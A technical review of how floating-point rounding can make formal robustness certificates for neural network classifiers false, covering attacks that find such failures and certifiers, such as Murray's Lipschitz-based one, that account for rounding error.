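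The smallest margin can be positive but tiny. If an image that a network classifies robustly is gradually changed into an image of another class, the smallest margin in the surrounding region, computed in exact arithmetic, changes continuously from positive to negative. Just before it reaches zero, it is smaller than any given rounding error. Even a complete verifier that makes no errors of its own must certify the image at that point, although the running program may still misclassify an input in the region.

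Jia and Rinard found such images by dimming test images, multiplying every pixel by the same factor. They looked for the point where MIPVerify certified the image but not one darker by less than 10^-7. They then used the verifier to find an input in the region with almost the smallest margin, and randomly changed its pixels by up to 2 × 10^-7 until the running program assigned it another class.

They did this for two small convolutional networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. The certificates allowed each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which are ordinary radii in robustness research. For each network they used 32 test images and five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, for a total of 320 cases.

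The search succeeded in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The Winograd method, which is faster than the other implementations but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the successes. In 18 cases the program misclassified the input from the verifier before any random changes.

A separate test supports rounding as the cause. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel of a certified image by up to 10^-6. No ReLU switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed in proportion to the change in the pixel. Instead, the computed scores fluctuated irregularly.

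The 82 successes do not measure how often certificates for ordinary images are false, because the search was designed to find borderline cases. The experiment also cannot separate Gurobi's rounding errors from the network's.

Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that overestimates how much the scores can change. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Its overestimates gave it a safety margin that MIPVerify lacked, but nothing guaranteed that the margin was large enough.

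### Certified radii that are too large

Some verifiers calculate a radius for each input and certify all points within it. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) looked for misclassified inputs inside such radii without dimming or otherwise altering the original test images.

Their simplest case was a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The exact distance from x to the boundary between the classes is

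R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A program rounds when it computes the dot product, the norm and the quotient, so the radius it computes can be larger than R. Jin and colleagues moved from x straight towards the boundary, as far as the computed radius allowed, and then tried many neighbouring floating-point inputs.

Measuring how far an input has moved also involves rounding, so attacks were judged by two rules. Under the looser rule, an attack succeeded if the distance computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic was within the radius. The stricter rule required a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance to be within the radius.

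| Classifier | Successful attacks, looser rule | Successful attacks, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, verifier β-CROWN | 2.6% | no test |
| Ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, solver-based verifier | 15.83% | no test |

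If the certificates were sound, every figure would be zero. The large differences between the columns suggest that many attacks under the looser rule succeed because the program underestimates the distance. The strict figures are better evidence of false certificates, but they exist only for linear classifiers.

The neural network tests reversed the order. Jin and colleagues first changed each image in steps of 10^-5 until the network chose another class, then measured the distance from the original and used a verifier to check whether the original was robust at that distance. None were, but the solver-based verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, and β-CROWN certified 53 of 2,078. The images were ordinary but the radii were borderline, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a verifier would be wrong at a radius fixed in advance.

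Certifying a slightly smaller radius than the computed one is not always safe. Jia and Rinard warned against verifying a network for 0.1 and claiming robustness for 0.09999, and Jin and colleagues later showed that no fixed reduction is always enough. The error in the radius was around the 13th decimal place for one MNIST image but reached about 1,000 for a linear classifier with very large inputs. Jin and colleagues could also construct linear classifiers for which reducing the radius by 0.1 did not stop the attack.

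One recommended defense is rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. The program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the exact value stays between them. It then certifies only the lower bound of the radius. With this change, none of the attacks on random linear classifiers succeeded. The method guarantees that the certified radius is no larger than the exact one, but the exact radius still describes the network in real arithmetic.

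### Wrong answers from current verifiers

Verifiers still give wrong answers that researchers attribute to rounding. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) compared four established tools with JET, their verifier, which uses rounded interval arithmetic on CPUs and graphics processors. They chose nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark for testing whether verifiers give correct answers. Each tool had five minutes per problem.

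Many verifiers try quick attacks first and attempt a proof only if the attacks find no counterexample. Tsao and Talbot switched these attacks off to test the proof methods alone. On two of the small problems, NeuralSAT, Marabou and JET all found counterexamples, but αβ-CROWN reported a proof for one problem on both the CPU and the GPU, and for the other on the CPU. PyRAT reported false proofs for both problems on the GPU.

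PyRAT controls the direction of rounding on a CPU but not on a GPU, where it relies on PyTorch, which offers no such control. Neither the CPU version of PyRAT nor JET made any errors, but PyRAT solved only one of the nine problems in time, and JET solved only two and timed out on the rest.

Tsao and Talbot call their results preliminary and do not trace the wrong answers to particular rounding errors. αβ-CROWN had made no mistakes on the whole benchmark in the 2025 international verification competition, where it ran with attacks enabled and different settings. But attacks can prevent a false certificate only when they find a counterexample, so the proof method itself has to be sound.

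They also gave Gurobi a system of six trigonometric equations. For three of the six unknowns, its answers were outside the intervals a rigorous solver had computed. The discrepancies were only about 10^-14, and the problem did not involve a neural network. The test shows that Gurobi's answers are not exact, but it does not show that the errors are large enough to affect a typical certificate.

An input may be a counterexample on one machine and not on another, so it can be hard to decide whether a verifier is wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes how the organisers tightened their rules for this reason. They used to accept counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Now a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if the input and the reference output meet the specification without any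 tolerance. The organisers fix the software version and the platform to make these judgements reproducible, but they acknowledge that in borderline cases the answer depends on the implementation.

### A certifier with exact arithmetic

In most of these experiments, either the verifier or the network could have caused the error. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a certifier that rules out the verifier's rounding errors as a cause. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. Dafny represents real numbers as exact fractions. The certifier rounds some of these fractions to save time, but adds a bound on the resulting error.

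The certifier begins by computing a Lipschitz constant L for the margin between each pair of classes. It multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers except the last, and then multiplies the result by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. This calculation happens once per network. For each input, the certifier then checks that

margin > L × ε

for every competing class, which takes about 8 milliseconds.

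An underestimated spectral norm could make certificates false. Power iteration, the usual way to compute these norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early is unsafe. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, but for a 128 × 128 matrix it can be about 11 times as large.

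To reduce the overestimate, the certifier multiplies the matrix by its transpose, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this with each result. After n rounds, it takes the Frobenius norm and then n successive square roots, which undo the squaring and shrink the overestimate. After 11 rounds, an overestimate by a factor of 11 shrinks to a factor of at most about 1.0012. The certifier rounds each square root up.

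An earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, which used floating-point arithmetic, computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a toy network with two weights of about 10^-38, and so certified every output at every distance. For the same network, the Dafny certifier computed a safe upper bound on the constant and did not certify the output at the boundary between the classes.

Tobler and colleagues applied their certifier to three networks trained to be robust. The radius ε is a straight-line distance between images, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

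| Test set | Hidden layers | Standard radius ε | Test images certified | Time to compute Lipschitz constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.3 | 95.74% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 12 | 0.25 | 83.65% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 19 hours |

On MNIST, attacks showed that at most 97.46 per cent of the test images could be robust, so fewer than two in a hundred were robust but not certified.

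The proof's one gap, which Tobler and colleagues acknowledge, is that its specification describes a network that computes in real arithmetic. If this certifier issues a false certificate, the likely cause is therefore the network's execution.

### Murray's search for false certificates

Murray used the same three networks to test whether such false certificates exist. A Lipschitz constant has to bound the steepest change anywhere in the network's input space, so it usually overestimates the change near a particular image. That overestimate could have been large enough to offset the rounding errors and prevent false certificates.

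The first search allowed any input that the format can represent. It started from a test image, found a nearby point that the network classified differently, and narrowed the segment between them to look for two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary, close enough that the certifier certified one as robust at a radius that included the other. Murray rechecked the distance and the certifier's inequality for every pair in exact arithmetic.

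This search found false certificates for all three networks, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each network in each format.

| Format | Unit roundoff u | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 4.9 × 10^-4 | about 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |
| float32 | 6.0 × 10^-8 | about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| float64 | 1.1 × 10^-16 | about 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

In each format, the smallest radius is close to the unit roundoff. The float32 radii are far too small to matter for stored images, because changing one pixel of an 8-bit image by a single brightness level moves the image by 1/255, or about 0.004, some 2,000 times the largest float32 radius in the table. But the largest float16 radii exceed 0.004. The float16 runs also required rounding the networks' weights to float16.

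The second search looked for false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radius. For each of the about 22,500 certified test images, Murray ran an attack that looked for an 8-bit image within that radius that the float32 network classified differently. The attack found none for the three networks as originally trained.

### Why the search found nothing at the standard radii

A false certificate needs rounding errors large enough to overcome two buffers. One is the slack s, the amount by which the computed margin at x exceeds L × ε. The other is the conservatism c of the method, the amount by which L × ε exceeds the actual fall in the exact margin between x and another input x′. If rounding changes the margin by e at x and by e′ at x′, then

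computed margin at x′ = s + c + e′ − e.

The program can change its classification only if e − e′ is at least s + c.

Suppose the computed margin at x is 0.7, L is 2 and ε is 0.3, so the slack is 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1. If the exact margin falls by 0.4 between x and x′, the conservatism is 0.2, and the two rounding errors must together reach 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for the certificate to fail. In a float32 network with a deviation of a few ten-thousandths, they would fall short by a factor of several hundred. Murray reports that most test images have slack to spare and that the rounding errors in these networks are very small.

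At tiny radii, an exact-arithmetic proof leaves little room for rounding error. The exact margin can change by at most L × ε in either direction, so the conservatism is at most 2 × L × ε and shrinks with the radius. Murray's first search also chose inputs with little slack. At a radius of 10^-7, ordinary float32 errors can be enough to make the proof fail for the running program.

The formula also explains how Jia and Rinard could find false certificates at ordinary radii. A complete verifier determines the smallest margin in the region, so it has no conservatism at the worst input. An image with almost no slack is then enough to produce a false certificate, and they could create such an image by dimming. With a Lipschitz certifier, dimming an image can remove the slack but usually leaves some conservatism.

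Murray's second search cannot prove that the certificates at the standard radii are true. There are far too many 8-bit images within those distances to try them all, and the attack was guided by a float64 version of the network. Jin and colleagues had found that such attacks can miss rounding failures, because the failures need not lie in the direction of the network's gradient. The search also started only from test images, and other images may have less slack. The result does not extend to networks from an untrusted source, since someone who controls the weights can void certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii.

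Rounding can separate two outputs by a fixed amount even when the inputs are as close as the format allows, so a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Murray's corrected certificate, which subtracts a bound on the deviation from the margin, rejects every false certificate that the searches found.

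## Proofs that account for rounding, and what they cost

To extend a robustness proof to the running program, a verifier has to bound the deviation at every input in the region, not just the tested one. Murray built the first certifier that does this quickly with a Lipschitz constant. It takes milliseconds per input on networks with up to about four million weights. Most tools that account for rounding in other ways either lose many more certificates or handle only much smaller networks.

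### Why the proof keeps the exact network

Computing a Lipschitz constant for the program itself fails because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount, however close their inputs are.

A program that adds 1 to a float32 number has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes the constant much larger. At the input 2^-24, the exact sum is midway between 1 and the next float32 number, 1 + 2^-23, and the tie rule rounds it to 1. The next possible input is only 2^-47 higher, but its sum is past the midpoint, so the program returns 1 + 2^-23. The output has moved 2^24 (about 17 million) times as far as the input. A finite constant always exists because a format has finitely many numbers, but one this large would be useless for certification.

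Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the deviation separately.

### The certificate step by step

The dot-product bound holds only if nothing overflows, so the certifier must first rule out overflow for every input in the region. No input within ε of x has a norm above ‖x‖ + ε. Multiplying this by the spectral norm of the first weight matrix and adding the norm of the bias gives an upper bound r_1 on the norm of the first layer's exact output. The same calculation bounds each later layer. The program's values can deviate from the exact ones by up to the bound D, so the numbers entering layer l have a norm of at most r_(l−1) + D_(l−1).

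For each layer the certifier then computes two numbers. S is the norm of the longest row of weights times r_(l−1) + D_(l−1), and bounds the sum of the magnitudes of any neuron's products. M is the largest single weight times the same factor, and bounds any one product. Leaving out a tiny term for subnormal numbers, the layer cannot overflow if

S(1 + g_n) + largest bias < F and M < F,

where F is the largest finite number in the format.

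The overflow check uses the deviation bound, and the deviation bound assumes that nothing overflows. To avoid circular reasoning, the certifier alternates between the two, one layer at a time. The input has no deviation, so the first layer's overflow check needs no earlier result. If the first layer passes, its deviation bound is valid and can be used in the second layer's check. All the networks that Murray tested in float32 and float64 pass these checks comfortably.

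The certifier runs the layer recursion for the deviation twice. The first run starts from ‖x‖ and gives E_x, a bound on how far rounding can move the margin at x. The second starts from ‖x‖ + ε and gives E_region, a bound that holds for every input in the region. E_region is larger because rounding errors grow with the magnitude of the numbers involved.

**The margin.** For each competing class, the certifier checks that

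computed margin at x − L × ε − (E_x + E_region) > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin. Both error bounds are necessary because the argument passes between the program and the exact network twice. The exact margin at x is at least the computed one minus E_x. Moving to another input x′ in the region lowers the exact margin by at most L × ε. The computed margin at x′ is then at least the exact one minus E_region.

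Suppose again that the computed margin is 0.7, L is 2 and ε is 0.3, which leaves 0.1 before rounding. Let x have norm 1 and let E_x be 0.0004. In a network without biases, the error bounds are almost exactly proportional to the starting norm, so E_region is (1 + 0.3) × 0.0004 = 0.00052. Subtracting both errors leaves a margin of about 0.099, so the certifier issues a certificate. If E_x were 0.05, E_region would be 0.065. Their sum, 0.115, would exceed 0.1, and the certifier would not issue a certificate.

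L only has to be valid inside the region, so a local Lipschitz constant, which is usually smaller, would also work. Murray uses the global constant because the certifier can compute it once per network instead of once per input.

### Tightening the bound with a float64 run

The recursion assumes the worst case at every layer, and these worst cases compound. Before deployment, an engineer can also run the network in float64 and compare its outputs with those from float32. Float64 represents every float32 weight exactly, so both programs approximate the same exact-arithmetic function.

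At x, the certifier computes the distance between the float32 and float64 values in the last hidden layer and adds the worst-case deviation of the float64 run, which is tiny. By the triangle inequality, the sum bounds the float32 deviation at x. This bound is usually much smaller than the one from the recursion.

One measurement shows how large the numbers in each layer are at x, though not the deviation at other inputs. The Lipschitz constant limits how much those numbers can grow within a distance ε. For example, with two layers of spectral norm 2, an input of norm 1 and a radius of 0.3, the recursion has to allow for a norm of 2 × 2 × 1.3 = 5.2 after the second layer. If the norm there is 1.5 in the float64 run at x, no input in the region can produce more than 1.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.7, apart from a negligible rounding term. The bound on the next layer's own rounding error is proportional to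 this norm, so it falls by almost half.

The result is still a proof for every input in the region. It requires an extra run per input, which raises the certification time on the CIFAR-10 network from 5.7 to 14.3 milliseconds.

### The certifier's own rounding, and what Rocq has checked

Murray's certifier computes everything except the spectral norms in exact fractions. Computing those norms exactly takes tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network, according to Murray. Murray keeps Tobler and colleagues' method, Gram iteration, but multiplies the matrices in float64 and adds a bound on the rounding error of each product, so the result can never fall below the true norm. For CIFAR-10 the calculation now takes 19.5 seconds, and each layer's bound agrees with the exact-arithmetic one to about ten digits. Simple formulas such as the Frobenius norm would be too loose, because they overestimate each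 hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, which makes the product of the norms over all the layers too large by a factor of at least 10,000.

The mathematics behind the certifier has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The proof takes its dot-product bound from LAProof, a library of formal error bounds for matrix arithmetic that Kellison and others published in 2023. Murray builds on LAProof to prove the overflow conditions, the recursion, the certificate, the float64 refinements and the norm calculation. The proof takes ten standard properties of the spectral norm as axioms.

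Some parts are proved only on paper. LAProof assumes rounding to nearest and adds products from first to last. The dot-product bound holds for any order, but Rocq has checked it only for this order. Rocq has also not checked the extension to runtimes that replace subnormal numbers with zero. Replacing them raises the absolute error per operation from 2^-150 to 2^-126 in float32, which is still negligible. TensorFlow is one such runtime, and Murray found no supported way to turn this behaviour off in float32. The experiments therefore ran the networks in NumPy, one operation at a time.

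The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that no proof covers, so a coding mistake could still produce a false certificate. Its exact-arithmetic core reproduced the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on their three networks, but the new rounding code has had only a careful audit. Murray used AI tools to develop both the proofs and the code, which is less of a concern for the proofs because Rocq checks every step and Murray reviewed the definitions and theorem statements.

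### How many certificates rounding costs

Murray tested six fully connected networks with ReLU activations. Three are the image classifiers of Tobler and colleagues. Two classify handwritten characters from EMNIST, one into 62 classes (ByClass) and the other into 47 (Balanced). The last sorts particle collisions from the HIGGS data set into two classes using 28 measured features. The percentages are the shares of the test set that received a certificate, with the networks running in float32.

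| Network | Radius ε | Test inputs | Exact arithmetic | Rounding included | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10,000 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 10,000 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 116,323 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 18,800 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 0.1 | 500,000 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
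| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 10,000 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

When the certifier accounts for rounding in float64, it accepts exactly the same inputs as in exact arithmetic, but in float16 it accepts none on any network.

A certificate can be lost even when rounding does not change the program's answer. For CIFAR-10, the bound on rounding removes 2,722 of the 4,612 certificates, although Murray's search at the standard radius had refuted none of them. Most of the loss probably comes from the difference between worst-case and actual rounding errors.

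The bound rejects certificates that rounding error makes unreliable. Murray also built sabotaged versions of the three image networks by adding a huge constant to one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in float32 it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. At the standard radii, the certifier accepts no input for any of these networks.

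### Why CIFAR-10 loses so many

The EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 1.16 percentage points, so network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 loss. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs relative to the radius. The rounding terms grow with ‖x‖ + ε, while the term L × ε grows only with ε, so rounding is a large part of what the margin has to cover when the input is large and the radius is small.

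| Network | (‖x‖ + ε) / ε | Average rounding terms relative to average L × ε |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-ByClass | 35 | 0.08 |
| HIGGS, width 512 | 52 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 207 | 1.09 |

For CIFAR-10, then, the margin has to be about twice as large as in exact arithmetic. The relative rounding terms are 14 times as large for CIFAR-10 as for EMNIST-ByClass, but the input ratio is only about 6 times as large, so it is probably not the whole explanation. Longer sums probably contribute too, since each neuron in the first layer adds 3,072 products for CIFAR-10 and 784 for EMNIST. Three networks are too few to separate these causes.

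Murray used HIGGS to isolate the effect of width, training networks with five hidden layers of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 neurons each and testing every network on 10,000 inputs. In exact arithmetic, all four networks were certified on about 82.5 per cent of inputs. Accounting for rounding lowered this share by 0.42 percentage points at the smallest width and by 5.93 at the largest. Float64 measurements recovered around four-fifths of the loss, leaving 1.4 points or less.

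Murray calls this growth modest, but the loss without measurements grew 14-fold while the width grew eightfold, and another such increase would eliminate nearly all the certificates. Nobody has tested networks that wide, so this is only a reason not to assume that the small losses in the table carry over to much larger networks.

### Linear bounds for every neuron

The main alternative for networks of this size is the DeepPoly method in ERAN, a verification toolkit from ETH Zürich. DeepPoly gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the neurons of the previous layer. For example, if the input x of a ReLU lies between −2 and 2, its output y satisfies 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 1. The verifier substitutes these bounds into one another, layer by layer, until the bounds on the scores depend only on the network's input. Unlike a separate interval for each neuron, these linear bounds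 can account for neurons that rise and fall together.

GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, accounts for rounding inside this calculation. It rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and widens every product by one more unit in the last digit to cover rounding in the network's own multiplications. Additions need no extra widening if the analysis uses the same floating-point format as the network, because the outward-rounded sums then contain the network's rounded sums.

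The analysis must therefore use the same floating-point format as the network. A float64 analysis certifies a float64 network and, in Murray's tests, lost nothing to rounding. To certify a float32 network, GPUPoly must run in float32, where its outward rounding accumulates with every substitution. On MNIST, 90.46 per cent of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified. On the other four image networks, the figure was at most 0.02 per cent.

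Murray also tried a more lenient version, which analyses the network in float64 and widens only the products by the float32 unit roundoff. This version allows too little rounding error in the network's additions, so it is not sound, but its errors favour GPUPoly. The next table gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and each tool certifies. Murray's float32 results include the float64 measurements.

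| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 | DeepPoly, exact | DeepPoly, float32 (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The difference is clearest in the CIFAR-10 row. DeepPoly does better there in exact arithmetic, but accounting for rounding removes more than nine-tenths of its results and less than a quarter of Murray's. Murray's certifier subtracts one rounding term from the margin, and this term grows from layer to layer with the spectral norms. DeepPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product in the analysis, and these allowances multiply through the chain of substitutions that makes the method precise.

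The comparison has limits because Murray designed the Lipschitz certifier and modified DeepPoly. The networks also come from a training method built around global Lipschitz constants, which probably favours a Lipschitz certifier. However, DeepPoly had the easier task, because it limits the change to each pixel separately and Murray chose limits that kept its region inside the one the Lipschitz certifier had to cover. DeepPoly was also slower, taking 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, while the Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

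### Mixed-integer programming

Jia and Rinard obtained their borderline images from a complete verifier that represents a network with linear constraints and 0-or-1 variables. In 2024, Yang, Chen and others presented FMIPVerify, which adapts this approach to floating-point networks. It covers the rounded results with ranges of real numbers, so the solver searches over everything the program might compute.

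This approach could in principle combine the precision of a complete method with soundness for the running program, but it scales poorly. According to Murray, its developers tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels (49 inputs instead of 784), and on networks about a tenth the size of those in Murray's study.

### Checking the C code

Another approach is to verify the program's source code instead of the exact function. Engineers already use tools such as CBMC and ESBMC to find bugs in ordinary software this way. These tools translate a C program and an assertion into a logical formula about the bits of the program's variables, and a solver then looks for values that violate the assertion. If the tool models the arithmetic correctly, rounding needs no separate bound, and the method is not limited to ReLU networks. But a single float32 multiplication produces thousands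 of logical conditions, and even a small network performs tens of thousands of multiplications.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program includes a property to check, which should hold in 450 programs and fail in 462. The group established the right answer for some programs by trying every float32 input, and for others by designing the network around a known answer. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

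| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, in which a tool reported a violation that does not exist. These waste an engineer's time but do not make a dangerous network look safe. PeSCo's ten errors were more serious because it reported properties as proved when they do not hold.

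Many false alarms came from programs that call mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose code the verifier does not have. When the group added a C implementation of these functions, almost all the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka on these programs disappeared. ESBMC solved somewhat fewer of these programs, probably because it had more code to analyse.

Size was a bigger obstacle. On average, a verifier correctly solved 42 per cent of the programs that contain a single small layer, but under 10 per cent in every category of complete networks. The largest category consists of 296 properties of networks that control tasks such as docking a spacecraft and have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of these, and the other seven verifiers solved none. No verifier solved any of the 35 programs in the category that includes a collision-avoidance system for F-16 aircraft.

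ESBMC did best among the tools that gave no wrong answers, solving 16 of 108 problems about small networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Ten of those 16 involved layers of only four neurons. For wider layers, it found some counterexamples but never completed a proof. The group that ran the study also develops ESBMC, but used it unmodified.

Progress has been uneven. The benchmark's first edition exposed a bug in ESBMC, and the tool's wrong answers fell from 295 to none in its 2024 version. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114.

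While building the benchmark, the group took 208 properties for which exact-arithmetic verifiers had found counterexamples and ran those counterexamples through float32 C code. For 206 of the properties, at least one counterexample still violated the property. This suggests that float32 rounding seldom undoes a violation found in exact arithmetic. It does not show how often rounding undoes a proof, because the group had no independent way to confirm the properties that verifiers had declared safe.

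It is unclear how much the tools could improve. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) gives one reason floating point is hard to analyse. In fixed-point arithmetic, each digit of a sum depends only on the digits in the same position and a carry, whereas floating-point numbers have to be aligned before they are added. If the exponent has a fixed width, verification still needs at most a polynomial amount of memory, but even within that bound it could take far too long to be practical.

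### Other tools from 2026

Most leading verifiers still assume the network computes in exact arithmetic. Murray puts αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou in this group, and αβ-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition. The competition's scoring also allows for rounding. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool receives full points for a counterexample whose output misses the required range by up to 10^-4.

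A different approach is to define the network and its arithmetic inside a proof assistant. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does this in Lean, which is similar to Rocq. It defines float32 bit by bit, including subnormal numbers and infinities, and proves that each basic operation returns the correctly rounded result as long as the values stay finite. A user can then state a theorem about the float32 network itself instead of a version with exact arithmetic. The proofs do not cover code for graphics processors, so the user has to assume or test that this code behaves as specified.

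This precision makes computation much slower. One training step for a small neural controller took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the explicit float32 definition, some 80,000 times as long. On 30 MNIST problems, Lean's own checks confirmed 6, while an external verifier reported 13. Even those 6 checks used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, and Lean cannot prove how these behave. For now, TorchLean is therefore more useful for stating exactly what a certificate covers than for producing many float32 certificates.

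Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, propose changing the program instead of the proof. Their software computes the most significant digits of a sum first and stops once those digits determine the next step. For example, a ReLU with a negative input needs only the sign. The program computes more digits when a decision is close, so it makes the same decisions as exact arithmetic would, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic applies to it directly.

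In one network with 8.9 million comparisons, 92 per cent needed only the first 8-bit block of digits. Comparisons in the convolutional layers never needed more than two blocks. The worst case, a comparison of two exactly equal numbers, took 1,151 blocks. A safety-critical system with strict deadlines would have to allow for such cases. The software also has considerable overhead, and the special hardware meant to remove it is unfinished.

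Kushner and colleagues call existing remedies for rounding far too inefficient for practical use. That description fits ERAN's float32 mode and the tools that check C code, but not Murray's certifier, at least for networks of fully connected layers with ReLU activations.

A certificate of Murray's kind also assumes that the processor's arithmetic stays within the error bounds. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) describes a test of this for low-precision code on graphics processors. Programmers usually accept such code if its output is within a hand-picked tolerance of a reference result. The paper's test instead derives the tolerance from the rounding operations in the code, so that under its model of rounding, a correct program has at most a chosen probability of failing. The test checks one run at a time, so it can reveal faulty code but cannot prove anything about a whole region of inputs.

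### How far floating point limits certification

Floating point does not prevent meaningful certification of networks like Murray's. An engineer who can run such a network in float64 need not lose any certificates. In float32, with measurements, five of the six networks lose about 1.5 percentage points or less.

Accounting for rounding lowers the share of CIFAR-10 images certified by 13 points even with measurements, but the exact-arithmetic method leaves a larger gap. Attacks showed that at least 33.4 per cent of the test images are not robust, and the exact method could certify 46.1 per cent, which leaves 20.5 per cent undecided even before rounding is considered. A tighter Lipschitz constant would help with both problems because it would leave more of the margin to cover rounding errors.

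The claim is much stronger outside this class of networks. Murray's theory probably already covers convolutional layers, but it would need additional error terms for tanh, separate normalisation steps and connections that skip layers. Nobody has yet shown how many certificates would still hold with these terms added. Budzinskiy and colleagues' worst-case bounds for transformers were too large to be useful, even in float32.

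Low-precision formats are the most serious limitation in practice. Kushner and colleagues note that small embedded devices often cannot run a full-precision network fast enough, so engineers store and process its numbers with fewer digits. In float16, neither Murray's certifier nor DeepPoly certified anything. Keeping the running totals in float32 should reduce the error bound enough to make certificates possible again, but Murray leaves this to future work. For now, an engineer who needs a certificate for a network of this size has to use float32 arithmetic throughout.

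## How operation order and hardware change the result

A network that uses float32 arithmetic throughout can still be computed in more than one way. The model file specifies the weights and layers, but the software library and processor determine the order of the additions. Two computers can therefore return different scores for the same model file and image.

The differences are usually tiny. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, give an example in which two Intel processors label a picture of a shirt "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gives the same label with 0.98742346. For another input, very close to the boundary between two classes, the Intel processors return "shirt" with 0.50000011 and the AMD processor returns "coat" with 0.49999996.

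### Where the differences come from

Processors speed up long sums by doing several additions at once. A vector instruction handles 4, 8 or 16 float32 numbers at a time, depending on the processor. Each position, or lane, keeps its own running total, and the program combines these totals at the end.

The exact value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 + 1 is 2. Adding from left to right in float32 gives 1, because rounding removes the first 1. If the sum is split between two vector lanes, one lane adds 2^24 and −2^24 while the other adds 1 and 1, and the total is 2. A program that divides a sum among several processor cores or graphics processors (GPUs) regroups the terms in a similar way.

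Fused multiply-adds can also change a result. If x = 1 + 2^-12, then x² = 1 + 2^-11 + 2^-24. Float32 has too few bits to keep the last term, so a machine that rounds x² before subtracting 1 + 2^-11 gets 0, while one that uses a fused instruction gets 2^-24. The compiler often decides which version runs. Its "fast-math" options also let it rearrange formulas as if the arithmetic were exact, and some replace subnormal numbers with zero.

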